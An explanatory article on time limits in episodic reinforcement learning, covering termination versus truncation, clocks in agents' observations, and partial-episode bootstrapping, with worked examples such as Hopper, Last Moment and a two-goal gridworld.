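# Time Limits and Clock Cues in Episodic Reinforcement Learning

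## Episodes, time limits and what the agent is shown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training usually proceeds in episodes, each of which is one run of interaction from a starting state to an ending or a reset. Most training set-ups also impose a time limit, which ends the episode after a fixed number of steps T, regardless of what the agent is doing. Less reward remains to collect as the limit approaches, so the step count helps predict how much is left. Researchers disagree about how a learning algorithm should handle this, and about whether the agent should see a clock at all.

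### A robot that hops

In *Hopper*, for example, a practice task in the Farama Foundation's open-source library Gymnasium, a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot has to hop forward. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds. At each step the agent receives an observation of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It responds with an action, here three torques, one for each hinge. The simulator computes the body's movement and returns the next observation and a reward. The reward is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode stops after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

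The agent chooses actions using a policy, which maps what the agent sees to an action or to probabilities over actions. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

The state is the full condition of the simulated world, and the observation is the part the agent receives, which may not be all of it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that maps states to observations. In Hopper, that function omits the robot's horizontal position by default, which encourages a policy that hops the same way wherever the robot is.

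Most of the theory assumes that states have the Markov property, meaning that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history can't improve a prediction of what comes next. Joint angles alone lack this property, because a leg at a given angle may be swinging forward or back. Adding the velocities fixes this. Once the episode has a deadline, Hopper's eleven numbers may no longer be enough, depending on whether the deadline counts as part of the task.

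### The return, with and without a limit

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in two forms. Without a time limit, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R_{t+1+i}$$

where R stands for the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. It also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after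 about 69. For the hopper, 100 steps is 0.8 seconds.

With a limit at step T, the sum simply stops there:

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i} R_{t+1+i}$$

The unlimited return counts all the reward the agent would earn if it carried on, while the cut return counts only the reward it earns by step T. The difference is γ^(T−t) G_T, the return after the limit discounted back to step t.

Take a hopper that moves steadily and earns 2 points at every step, with γ = 0.99. Its unlimited return is always 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. Its cut return shrinks as the limit approaches:

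| Steps remaining | Return without a limit | Return cut at T |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 199.99 |
| 500 | 200 | 198.7 |
| 100 | 200 | 126.8 |
| 10 | 200 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 |

The robot's posture and speed may be identical in every row. The two returns barely differ until the last few hundred steps of the episode, because discounting gives distant rewards almost no weight. A discount factor closer to 1 would spread the difference over more of the episode. At γ = 1, the return cut off by the time limit is 2 points times the number of steps remaining, while the return without a limit grows indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues note that a task with a real deadline therefore needs no discounting, though practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 to favour early rewards.

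If the unlimited return is the real target, leaving out rewards after the time limit introduces an error. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds this error with a geometric series. If no reward exceeds r_max, rewards more than n steps past the limit add at most r_max γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the discounted return from any step before the limit. For the steady hopper, the simulation would have to run 528 steps past the nominal limit before the neglected remainder fell below 1 point.

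### Value functions and bootstrapping

An agent cannot see its future return, so most algorithms estimate it. The value function of a policy gives the return to expect from a state if the agent follows that policy from then on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

One way to estimate it is to wait until an episode is over, add up the rewards that actually followed each state, and average over many episodes. These are Monte Carlo methods. The other way is to learn at every step, from the reward r just received and the current estimate for the next state s′. The target for the update is

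$$y = r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$$

where the hat marks an estimate. The algorithm then moves its estimate for the old state s a fraction α of the way towards the target. This is bootstrapping: updating one value estimate with another.

Suppose the hopper is in a state with an estimated value of 150. It takes one step, earns 2 points, and arrives in a state with an estimated value of 160. With γ = 0.99, the target is 2 + 0.99 × 160 = 160.4. With α = 0.1, the agent raises the old estimate by a tenth of the difference, from 150 to 151.04, without waiting for the episode to end.

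The drawback is that an error in the estimate for s′ carries over into the estimate for s, then into the estimates for the states that lead to s, and so on backwards. A wrong assumption about the last state of an episode can therefore distort the algorithm's estimates for much earlier states.

### How episodes end

Hopper episodes can end in two ways. If the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the robot is treated as having fallen and the episode ends. This is termination, an ending that is part of the task, and no reward can follow it. Theorists often represent it as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero, so that the formula for the unlimited return still applies. If the robot is still hopping at step 1,000, the simulator stops the episode. This is truncation, a cut-off imposed from outside the task,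 and the robot could have earned more reward if the episode had continued.

Termination and truncation call for different updates. If the hopper falls on the step in the example above, it earns only the 1 point for its speed. The value of what comes next is zero, so the target is 1 and the estimate drops from 150 to 135.1. If the episode instead reaches its time limit on that step, the robot is still upright in a state worth an estimated 160, and the usual advice is to keep the target at 160.4. Current software makes this distinction. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast GPU routines for reinforcement learning, uses a successor value of zero for a terminated step and a user-supplied continuation value for a truncated step.

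A time limit is the usual cause of truncation, but not the only one. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* also counts ending an episode because a robot goes out of bounds as truncation, provided the boundary is a practical restriction and not part of the problem.

Some deadlines are terminations rather than truncations. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. The designer can treat the finish as either. If it is a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly that many laps, and it loses no reward by taking a line that would put the car into the wall just after the finish. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it takes the last corners more safely and gives up some reward within the measured laps.

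### Why designers impose limits

Theoretical work often lets an agent act forever, but Towers and colleagues note that researchers have only finite time for experiments. An untrained agent can also get stuck; the Farama Foundation, explaining the limits in Gymnasium, gives the example of agents that would otherwise wander in circles indefinitely. A time limit guarantees that such an episode ends and a new one begins. It also helps with batching, which means collecting experience in blocks, often from many copies of the simulator at once, before each round of learning.

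Pardo and colleagues value frequent resets mainly for the varied experience they provide. Resetting to diverse starting points exposes the agent to more of the world and can keep it from settling on a policy that works only in one small region. They built a task with no end, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and the target then moves elsewhere. They still reset it every 50 steps during training, usually long enough to reach one target, because an agent rewarded only on success needs many different attempts to learn from.

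How much a limit matters depends on the kind of task beneath it. The Farama Foundation distinguishes three:

- A finite-horizon task ends after a fixed number of steps, as a game of exactly ten rounds does.
- An indefinite-horizon task must end, but after no set number of steps, as a maze does when the agent finds the exit.
- A continuing task has no end, like the control of a chemical plant.

In a finite-horizon task, the deadline is a termination. Chen and colleagues therefore give such a task a separate value function for every step, V₁(s), V₂(s) and so on up to the horizon H. Each one sums the undiscounted rewards from that step to the end, and the value after step H is zero. In an indefinite-horizon or continuing task, the designer adds any time limit. A continuing task needs one for its episodes to end.

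In Hopper, it can be hard to say whether the time limit is part of the task or an addition to it, because the simulator runs identically in both cases. The limit is part of the task if the aim is to get as far as possible in eight seconds, which gives the task a finite horizon. It is an addition if the aim is to hop forward and stay upright, because that task continues until the robot falls.

### How time reaches the agent

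In the simplest setup, the agent receives no information about time. None of the eleven numbers in Hopper's observation is a clock. Pardo and colleagues point out that other inputs can correlate with time, such as the distance a robot has covered, but Hopper's default observation also leaves out horizontal position. If the robot has the same posture and velocities at step 10 and step 990, the agent receives the same observation at both steps.

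Alternatively, the designer can make the agent time-aware by adding the time to its observation. Gymnasium has a wrapper for this, a small piece of code that sits between the simulator and the agent and alters what passes between them. The Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* demonstrates it on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. The wrapper adds a fifth number to the usual four in the observation. This number is 0 at the start, and after the first step it is 1, or 0.002 if the user chooses to scale time from 0 to 1.

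Pardo and colleagues instead give the agent the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1. Elapsed and remaining time carry the same information when T is fixed, but only the remaining time shows how close the end is when T varies between episodes. SB3 Contrib's *Gym Wrappers*, which documents add-ons for a popular training library, describes a similar wrapper with a test mode that holds the time input at zero. Users can then check whether the agent has just learned a fixed sequence of actions based on the time input.

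Agents that learn from images may also see the time, even if nobody chose to make them time-aware, because an image can happen to contain a clock. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) examined one example, the on-screen timer in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The timer takes up only a few of the thousands of pixels in a frame, and no label marks those pixels as a clock. If they help to predict reward, training may lead the agent to rely on them.

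There are three views of these arrangements. The first is that a deadline is part of the task, so the agent must see the remaining time. Otherwise, situations that call for different values or actions look identical to it, a problem called state aliasing. The second is that the limit is only a training device, so value estimates should include rewards expected after it by continuing to bootstrap from the last state, a method that Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. The third is that a visible clock is a shortcut that predicts reward in training without affecting it, so designers should hide it from the agent.

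## The view that a deadline is part of the task and the agent must see it

If a task stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action may depend on how many steps are left. An agent that cannot tell has to act the same way early and late. Control theorists have long taken this for granted, but Pardo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning researchers largely overlooked it in both their papers and their benchmarks. On this view, leaving the deadline out of the agent's input is a design mistake.

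### Working backwards from the deadline

Dynamic programming is a way to compute the best policy when the designer knows the rules of the world completely. With a deadline, the computation starts at the end. Chen and colleagues begin with the zero value after the final step H and work back to step 1, using two equations:

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}^*(s')]$$

$$V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a)$$

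Here Q is the return from taking action a in state s at step h and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V is the Q of the best action. The expectation averages over the possible next states s′. On the last step, Q is just the immediate reward. On the step before, Q is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state with one step left, and so on back to the first step.

The policy also depends on the step, so the agent may choose different actions in the same state at different steps. Chen and colleagues note that at least one of the best policies is always deterministic, so an agent that sees both the state and the step never needs to choose at random.

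A learning agent doesn't know the rules and has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and updates it using the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The obvious way to apply such methods to tasks with a deadline is to add time to the state and run an algorithm designed for endless tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (Harada, 1997) showed that this works but wastes experience, because the algorithm doesn't use what the designer already knows about the problem's structure. If the world behaves the same way at every step, a move observed with ten steps left also shows what can happen with nine left. An algorithm that treats these as unrelated states has to learn the same fact separately for each.

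Pardo and colleagues allow rewards and rules to change over time, so the agent cannot learn about several remaining times from one move. They therefore accept the simpler but less efficient approach. *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021) proves that updates to step-numbered values are stable and converge, with probability 1, to the optimal values.

### A stack of identical worlds

Pardo and colleagues describe a time-limited task as a stack of T copies of the same world, one for each step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and the episode ends after the last one. Each copy is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a world whose states have the Markov property. The whole stack is one too, provided the state includes which copy the agent is in.

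Hopper usually has a limit of 1,000 steps, so its full state includes the time remaining as well as the robot's physical state. The agent observes eleven numbers that describe the robot but not the time remaining, so two states that differ only in remaining time look identical to it. This is called state aliasing, and it is central to this view. It makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the world has the Markov property but the agent's observations don't identify the state.

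An agent that cannot see the time remaining can only treat the deadline as chance. An episode sometimes ends in a state where it continued on other visits, and nothing in the observation predicts which will happen. The apparent probability of an ending also depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent spends the whole episode in its starting state, it is there for T steps, one of which ends the episode, so the chance that a step there ends the episode appears to be 1/T, or 20% with a limit of 5. If it always leaves on the first step, that chance appears to be zero. The environment's rules are the same in both cases, but to the agent they seem to change whenever its policy does. Experience gathered under an old policy therefore reflects a rate of endings that no longer applies.

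Hiding the remaining time also distorts the value estimates. A time-aware agent learns a separate value for each combination of state and remaining time. At the last step, its target is the reward r alone. At every other step, the target is r plus the discounted estimate for the next state with one step fewer remaining. These targets don't conflict, because the last step has its own input. An agent that can't see the time applies both rules to a single estimate for each state. It uses r alone when the limit falls there and bootstraps when it doesn't, so the estimate settles on an average of the two targets.

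*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives a bound on how wrong that average must be. If one input has two different true values, any single estimate misses at least one of them by at least half the difference. With γ = 0.99, the steady hopper, which earns 2 points a step, has a cut return of 199.99 with 1,000 steps left and 2 with one step left. A single estimate must therefore be wrong by at least about 99 points at one of those times. Without discounting, the true values are 2,000 and 2, and the error is at least 999.

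Liu and Jing derived the bound for a different kind of clock. A high-level policy picks a subgoal every few steps and a low-level policy pursues it, so the clock measures the time until the next subgoal. Their method succeeded in 32.8% of trials on AntFall, a task that combines four-legged walking with moving an object, compared with 9.6% for an earlier method, HIRO. Every version in their ablations kept the remaining-time values, so that gain is little evidence about the clock itself, but the bound doesn't depend on the experiment.

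A wrong value estimate does not necessarily lead to a wrong action. The steady hopper's best move may be to keep hopping whether its estimate is 200 or 100. The clock changes what the agent should do only if the ranking of the actions changes as the deadline approaches.

### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues built a minimal example of such a change. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B and earn 1 point. B has no exit, and the agent loses 1 point for every step it spends there. The episode lasts T steps.

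With T = 5 and no discounting, jumping at once earns 1 point and then loses 4, for a total of −3. Never jumping earns 0. Waiting for four steps and jumping on the fifth earns 1, because the episode ends before the trap costs anything. Working backwards gives the value of each action in state A, assuming the best play afterwards:

| Steps remaining | Jump now | Stay now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
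| 1 | 1 | 0 | Jump |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Stay |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Stay |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | Stay |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | Stay |

An agent that sees only "A" cannot follow this table. Pardo and colleagues state that, for any T above 1, such an agent cannot master the task and can do no better than stay in place. The first claim is right, but the second is true only when T is 3 or more. It is false for T = 2, at least without discounting.

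The agent sees the same thing at every step, so it can only choose a fixed probability p of jumping. With T = 2, a jump on the first step earns 1 − 1 = 0. A jump on the second earns 1 and happens with probability (1 − p)p. The expected return is therefore p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2, compared with 0 for never jumping.

With T = 3, jumping on the first, second or third step earns −1, 0 or 1. A fixed p makes a jump on the first step at least as likely as one on the third, and the expected return, p[(1 − p)² − 1], is negative for any p above zero. Longer limits add early jumps with even lower rewards. At T = 5 the coin-tosser loses about 2.09 points on average. So the exception is narrow, and even at T = 2 the coin-tosser earns only a quarter of what a time-aware agent gets.

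By then, random choice was already a familiar remedy for missing information. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) included random policies when searching for policies for agents that do not work out the hidden state. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), which studies policies that use only the current observation, cites several problems in which random policies did better than deterministic ones, but also later experiments that question how general the advantage is.

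Letting the policy vary with time is another remedy, and it can help even in a task that never ends. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with an endless row of cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 point and moves the agent right, while the other loses 1 point and sends it back to the first cell. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always knew its position would earn a return of 10. The best deterministic policy based on appearance alone earns 4.02. Letting the policy vary over a repeating three-step cycle raises the best return to 7.48, and a nine-step cycle raises it to 9.61. A longer cycle isn't always better, since a four-step cycle gives only 6.18.

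This supports the general point that a policy without a clock can perform much worse when the observation hides part of the state. It supports the claim about deadlines less strongly, because the row of cells has no deadline. The step count helps there by partly making up for the position the agent can't see.

Better estimation alone does not solve Last Moment. Bootstrapping can spread value to states from which the agent has no time to reach the reward, as happens in Pardo and colleagues' gridworld with two goals. They point out that Monte Carlo methods avoid this fault because they use complete returns. But in Last Moment, a Monte Carlo agent without a clock still has only one observation, "A", and needs two different actions for it.

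### Taking risks when time is short

Queue of Cars, another task from Pardo and colleagues, requires the agent to keep adjusting how much risk it takes, whereas Last Moment only requires it to time a single jump. The agent drives a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. A collision ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

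The arithmetic is easiest with the car one slot from the exit. Suppose that an overtaking attempt that neither succeeds nor ends in a collision leaves the car where it was. The chances of getting out, with the best choices afterwards, are then:

| Steps remaining | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The driver should stay in the queue until the final step and overtake only then. An agent that can't see how much time is left can't do this, because it must use the same policy in that slot however many steps remain. If it always stays in the queue, it gets out 99.9% of the time with ten steps left but only 50% of the time with one. If it always overtakes, it gets out about 89% of the time with ten steps left and 80% with one.

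Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full nine-slot task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy using a learned value function. The time-aware agent learned to adapt its choices to both its position and the remaining time, and the researchers judged its policy optimal. Standard PPO learned different, poorer strategies depending on the random seed.

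### Tests on simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues designed both of those tasks to make time matter. They also compared the two kinds of agent on 19 existing control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including Hopper. The time-aware version of PPO received the remaining time as an extra input, but both versions otherwise used the same settings and the same ten random seeds. The time limit was 1,000 steps in every task except Reacher, where it was 50.

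They report that the clock significantly improved performance and stability on a number of the 19 tasks, though not on all of them. With γ = 0.99, the standard agent often kept pace at first and then levelled off, as on the two-legged Walker2d and on Humanoid. Their explanation is that a clumsy robot falls long before the limit, so the limit hardly affects what it learns. As the robot improves, it reaches the limit more often, and similar states start to yield inconsistent returns. If that is right, short training runs will make hiding the time look less harmful than it is.

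The gap was wider with γ = 1, and the standard agent's performance often collapsed. This fits the explanation, since the undiscounted return depends on the remaining time throughout the episode, not just near its end.

On InvertedPendulum, in which a cart keeps a pole upright, the time-aware agent quickly learned value estimates that declined towards the deadline, in an exponential curve with discounting and a straight line without it. The standard agent slowly learned a constant estimate at about the average.

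The steady hopper shows roughly how large a flat line's error can be. If the hopper always completes its 1,000 steps, its average cut return with γ = 0.99 is about 180, which is within roughly 20 points of the true value for the first 840 steps and badly wrong only towards the end. With γ = 1, the average is 1,001 while the true value falls steadily from 2,000 to 2, so the estimate is far off for most of the episode.

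Seeing the clock also changed how the agents behaved. In a version of Hopper limited to 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish", since the robot gains extra distance and the episode ends before it lands. The standard agent never learned to do this. With γ = 1, its training became very unstable, and it sometimes stayed in place and collected the bonus for remaining upright.

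If the aim is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, the lunge is correct, because losing balance after the last step doesn't affect the score. But Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would generally fall if the simulation continued, so the policy is useless for hopping indefinitely. The comparison on the 19 tasks also depends on the aim, because it scores agents by the reward they collect before the time limit. Its standard agent treats the limit as a true ending but cannot see it. The comparison therefore shows that a visible deadline is better than an invisible one, but it doesn't test the clock against partial-episode bootstrapping, which continues the value estimate past the limit.

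### Why agents without a clock often do well

Pardo and colleagues note that agents that can't see the time fail less often than these arguments would suggest, and they offer several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it, as in a standard set of Atari games with a limit of five minutes. The discount factor may be low enough to make the end of the episode unimportant from most states. Or the agent may rarely meet the same state with different amounts of time left. For example, a robot that always starts from the same line and runs at the same speed passes each point on the track at about the same step.

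In that last case, the robot's position also works as a clock if the agent can see it. Pardo and colleagues list such clues as a separate reason, with distance travelled as their example. Such an agent has some information about the time, so its success is no evidence that time doesn't matter.

Memory can have the same effect. Many agents receive a stack of recent observations or use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. A recurrent network could in principle count the steps of Last Moment and jump on the fifth. Pardo and colleagues accept that such methods help to some extent, but they consider it much simpler to give the agent the time directly. This also makes the learned policy easier to diagnose, because a researcher can vary the time input and see how the actions change.

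These reasons limit the claim but don't refute it. Hiding the time does little harm when the deadline is remote or when the agent can infer the time from something else. Neither condition holds for an agent without memory in Last Moment with T = 5 and no discounting.

### When the limit changes between episodes

So far T has been the same in every episode, so the agent could count its own steps, as Pardo and colleagues note. Liu and Jing require more generally that the agent be able to recover the remaining time from its input, which it can do from a clock showing elapsed time and a known schedule.

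If the limit varies and the agent doesn't know it, seeing the elapsed time is no longer enough. Suppose each episode of Last Moment is equally likely to last 5 or 10 steps. An agent that sees only elapsed time doesn't know at step 5 whether this is its last chance to jump. Jumping then earns 1 point in a short episode but −4 in a long one, an average of −1.5. The agent does best by waiting until step 10 to jump, which earns nothing in short episodes but 0.5 on average. An agent that sees the remaining time earns 1 in every episode. For this reason, Pardo and colleagues always supplied remaining time, even though their own limits were fixed. They add that a physical robot could use real clock time instead of a step count.

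*Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) studies tasks whose time limit can change between episodes. In its example, an agent chooses where to have lunch. On a free day, the agent aims to reach the best restaurant, however far away it is. On a busy day, it has five steps, and arriving late scores −10 regardless of the food. Reinke calls such problems time-adaptive Markov decision processes. The agent knows the objective for the current episode but may meet that objective only once, so it can't rely on learning a new policy each time.

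One of Reinke's solutions, the n-Step Ensemble, uses Harada's recursion. It learns a separate value function for each number of steps n, building each one on the function for n − 1:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + Q_{n-1}(s', a^*_{n-1}(s'))]$$

Here a* is the best action with n − 1 steps to go. One observed move updates all of these functions in parallel. An algorithm that treats each remaining time as a separate state loses this efficiency. At the start of an episode, the agent picks the policy that best suits the current objective.

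Reinke tested this in a gridworld with seven possible destinations. The more distant ones gave larger rewards, and one move in ten went in a random direction. There were nine objectives in all, and the objective changed every 6,000 episodes. After an initial period of learning, the ensemble adapted to each new objective immediately. Ordinary Q-learning needed about 3,000 episodes each time, even though Reinke gave it the elapsed time as an extra input.

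The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble. The Q-learning agent learned new values from scratch for every objective, so it couldn't reuse what it had learned, and Reinke didn't compare the ensemble with a single agent that received the remaining time as an input. The ensemble can also miss strict limits because it selects policies by their average reward and average duration, and a route that averages five steps will sometimes take six. Reinke describes the selection rule as an approximation that often works well.

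A second method in the same work, the Independent γ-Ensemble, bears on whether discounting can replace a clock. It learns policies for many discount factors instead of many step counts, on the idea that a low γ favours nearby rewards much as a tight deadline does. It adapted just as quickly, but it did not learn, under any discount factor, to choose the destination that was best for one of the nine objectives. Discounting makes a reward worth a little less with every step of delay, even when the agent would still meet the deadline.

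When the deadline is part of the task, the Farama Foundation considers it essential to include the time remaining in the state, and it points users to Gymnasium's clock wrapper, TimeAwareObservation. In one note, the foundation describes the wrapper's output as the steps remaining, but the wrapper counts up. If the limit T varies between episodes, the designer therefore has to supply T as well or convert the count to steps remaining. Dividing the count by each episode's limit wouldn't be enough, because 0.9 would mean 50 steps left in a 500-step episode but 5 in a 50-step episode.

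## The view that a time limit is only a training device and value continues past it

If a designer wants a robot that can hop indefinitely, a robot that dives forward just before step 300 has learned the wrong thing. The designer could train it without a time limit, but would then lose the varied experience that frequent resets provide. Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the limit and changing how the agent values the last state. When an episode ends only because of the time limit, the agent should still count the reward it could have earned by continuing.

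### Adding back the missing reward

The unlimited return splits into the reward before the limit and the reward after it. Pardo and colleagues therefore write the value of a state as

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t} v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s]$$

where S_T is the state in which the limit stops the episode. The steady hopper, which earns 2 points a step with γ = 0.99, has a cut return of 126.8 with 100 steps left. Its last state is worth 200, which discounting over 100 steps reduces to 73.2. The two parts add up to 200, and they do so however many steps remain. The remaining time drops out of the value function, so the agent doesn't need a clock to learn it.

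The agent never observes the reward after the limit, so it has to use its own estimate. This is partial-episode bootstrapping. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

A standard agent has no clock and treats the time limit as an ending, so it uses r alone in both cases. This produces the averaged estimates described earlier.

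The method needs a discount factor below 1 in a task with no end. With γ = 1, the steady hopper's target would always be 2 points above its estimate for the next state, and no finite estimate could satisfy that.

PPO needs one more change, because it adjusts its policy using advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) computes it backwards through a block of experience:

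$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here δ is the prediction error on one step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly later errors count. In *rl-triton*, both kinds of ending cut this chain so that the next episode doesn't affect the advantage, but only a termination sets V(s_{t+1}) to zero. Pardo and colleagues report that their method requires only one change to GAE, which is to continue bootstrapping from the last state at a time limit.

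The hopper from the earlier example leaves a state worth an estimated 150, earns 2 points and arrives in a state worth 160. If the time limit falls on that step, the correct error is 2 + 158.4 − 150 = 10.4. An agent that treats the limit as a fall computes 2 − 150 = −148, which is 158.4 too low. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, about 94% of the mistake carries back from each step to the one before it, so an action ten steps before the limit looks about 86 points worse than it was.

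The value must also come from the state before the reset. This is easy to get wrong because simulators that run many copies of a task usually reset each copy automatically, so the observation they return after the last step belongs to the next episode. If a freshly reset hopper is worth 120, the target in the example becomes 120.8 instead of 160.4. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of simulated tasks, stores each episode's final observation separately so that the learning algorithm can still use it.

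### Two goals and three steps

Pardo and colleagues' Two-Goal Gridworld shows how the three treatments of a limit lead to different policies. The agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions or stay still. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50 points and ends the episode, and reaching the bottom-left corner earns 20. The agent loses 1 point for each move but none for staying still. A time limit stops the episode after three steps. The agents used tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and acted at random during training.

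A cell next to the large goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 to every agent, because one step is always enough. The trouble starts one cell further away. About a third of all visits to that cell fall on the last step of an episode. The standard agent counts only the cost of the move on those visits and bootstraps on the rest, so its estimate settles at

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) \approx 31.3$$

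This is not the right value at any time. With one step left, the best choice is to stay put and earn 0. With two or three steps left, or with no limit, the cell is worth 47.5. The same calculation for cells further away, leaving the small goal aside, gives:

| Moves to the large goal | Standard agent's estimate | True value, 1 step left | True value, 3 steps left | True value, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
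| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 0 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time. The time-aware agent heads for the nearest goal if it has enough steps and otherwise stays where it is. The bootstrapping agent heads for the large goal from everywhere.

Suppose a cell is two moves from the small goal and six from the large one. The standard agent values the route to the small goal at 11.5 and the route to the large one at 3.6, so it heads for the small goal. Without a time limit, the routes are worth 17.8 and 41.7. The standard agent ranks them in the wrong order because it multiplies the value of the next cell by 0.66 at each move instead of 0.99.

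Pardo and colleagues point out that the best time-limited policy here doesn't require a clock, because an agent that sets out only for goals within three moves of its starting cell will always arrive in time. So the standard agent fails because the limit corrupts its estimates during training, not because it lacks information when it acts.

The bootstrapping agent learns routes longer than any episode it has experienced. Each episode has at most three moves, but over many episodes the value of a cell spreads to its neighbours and then to theirs. The random starting cells matter because they ensure that some episodes begin in every part of the grid.

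The factor of 0.66 also gives a rough idea of the harm in other tasks. If every episode runs to its limit, and the limit is equally likely to fall in any state, the standard agent in effect multiplies γ by 1 − 1/T. With γ = 0.99, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 91 under a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 under 200 and 34 under 50. Mishandling the limit therefore does the most harm when training episodes are short.

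### Runs far longer than the training episodes

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d with episodes limited to 300 steps, then evaluated them on episodes limited to a million. PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO on both tasks. For comparison, they also trained standard PPO with the usual 1,000-step limit. They concluded that short training episodes are sufficient if the agent bootstraps at the limit.

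Their most striking result, a simulated robot that hops for over two hours, comes from a different experiment, in which training episodes were limited to 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds. Pardo and colleagues described this experiment, which used 40 random seeds, in a 2017 workshop version of the work. The standard agent's longest run in evaluation was 7,238 steps, just under a minute, and it reached that length with only one seed. The bootstrapping agent reached the million-step cap seven times. Such runs were rare, given that the researchers evaluated every agent after each 10,240 steps of training, and training lasted millions of steps. The experiment shows that an agent trained on 1.6-second episodes can learn to hop for hours, but not that it does so reliably.

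The two agents differ more on the Infinite Cube Pusher, the endless ball-and-cube task described earlier. Its 50-step training episodes seldom contain a second reward, so the agent has to rely on bootstrapping to learn that a good position after the first target has value. Evaluation episodes lasted 1,000 steps, long enough for several targets. Pardo and colleagues report that the bootstrapping agent drastically outperformed standard PPO. In the workshop version, the bootstrapping agent reached 36 targets in its best episode, against 21 for the standard agent, whose performance also declined after some time in training. Tuning often distorts such tests, but the comparison looks fair in that respect, because the researchers tuned the setting that encourages exploration and found that the same value worked best for both agents.

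### Learning from old experience

Many algorithms use experience replay, which stores past moves in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. It works badly if the stored endings depend on a policy the agent no longer follows, as they do when the agent treats time limits as terminations. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a gridworld that Zhang and Sutton had used to show that a badly sized buffer can seriously slow learning. The agent starts in a fixed cell, loses 1 point at every step and has 200 steps to find the goal. During training, it chooses one action in ten at random.

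In results averaged over 30 seeds, ordinary Q-learning's performance fell very quickly as the buffer grew. Partial-episode bootstrapping changes only one thing, which is that the agent continues to bootstrap when the time limit stops an episode. With this change, the agent learned much faster, and the size of the buffer had almost no effect.

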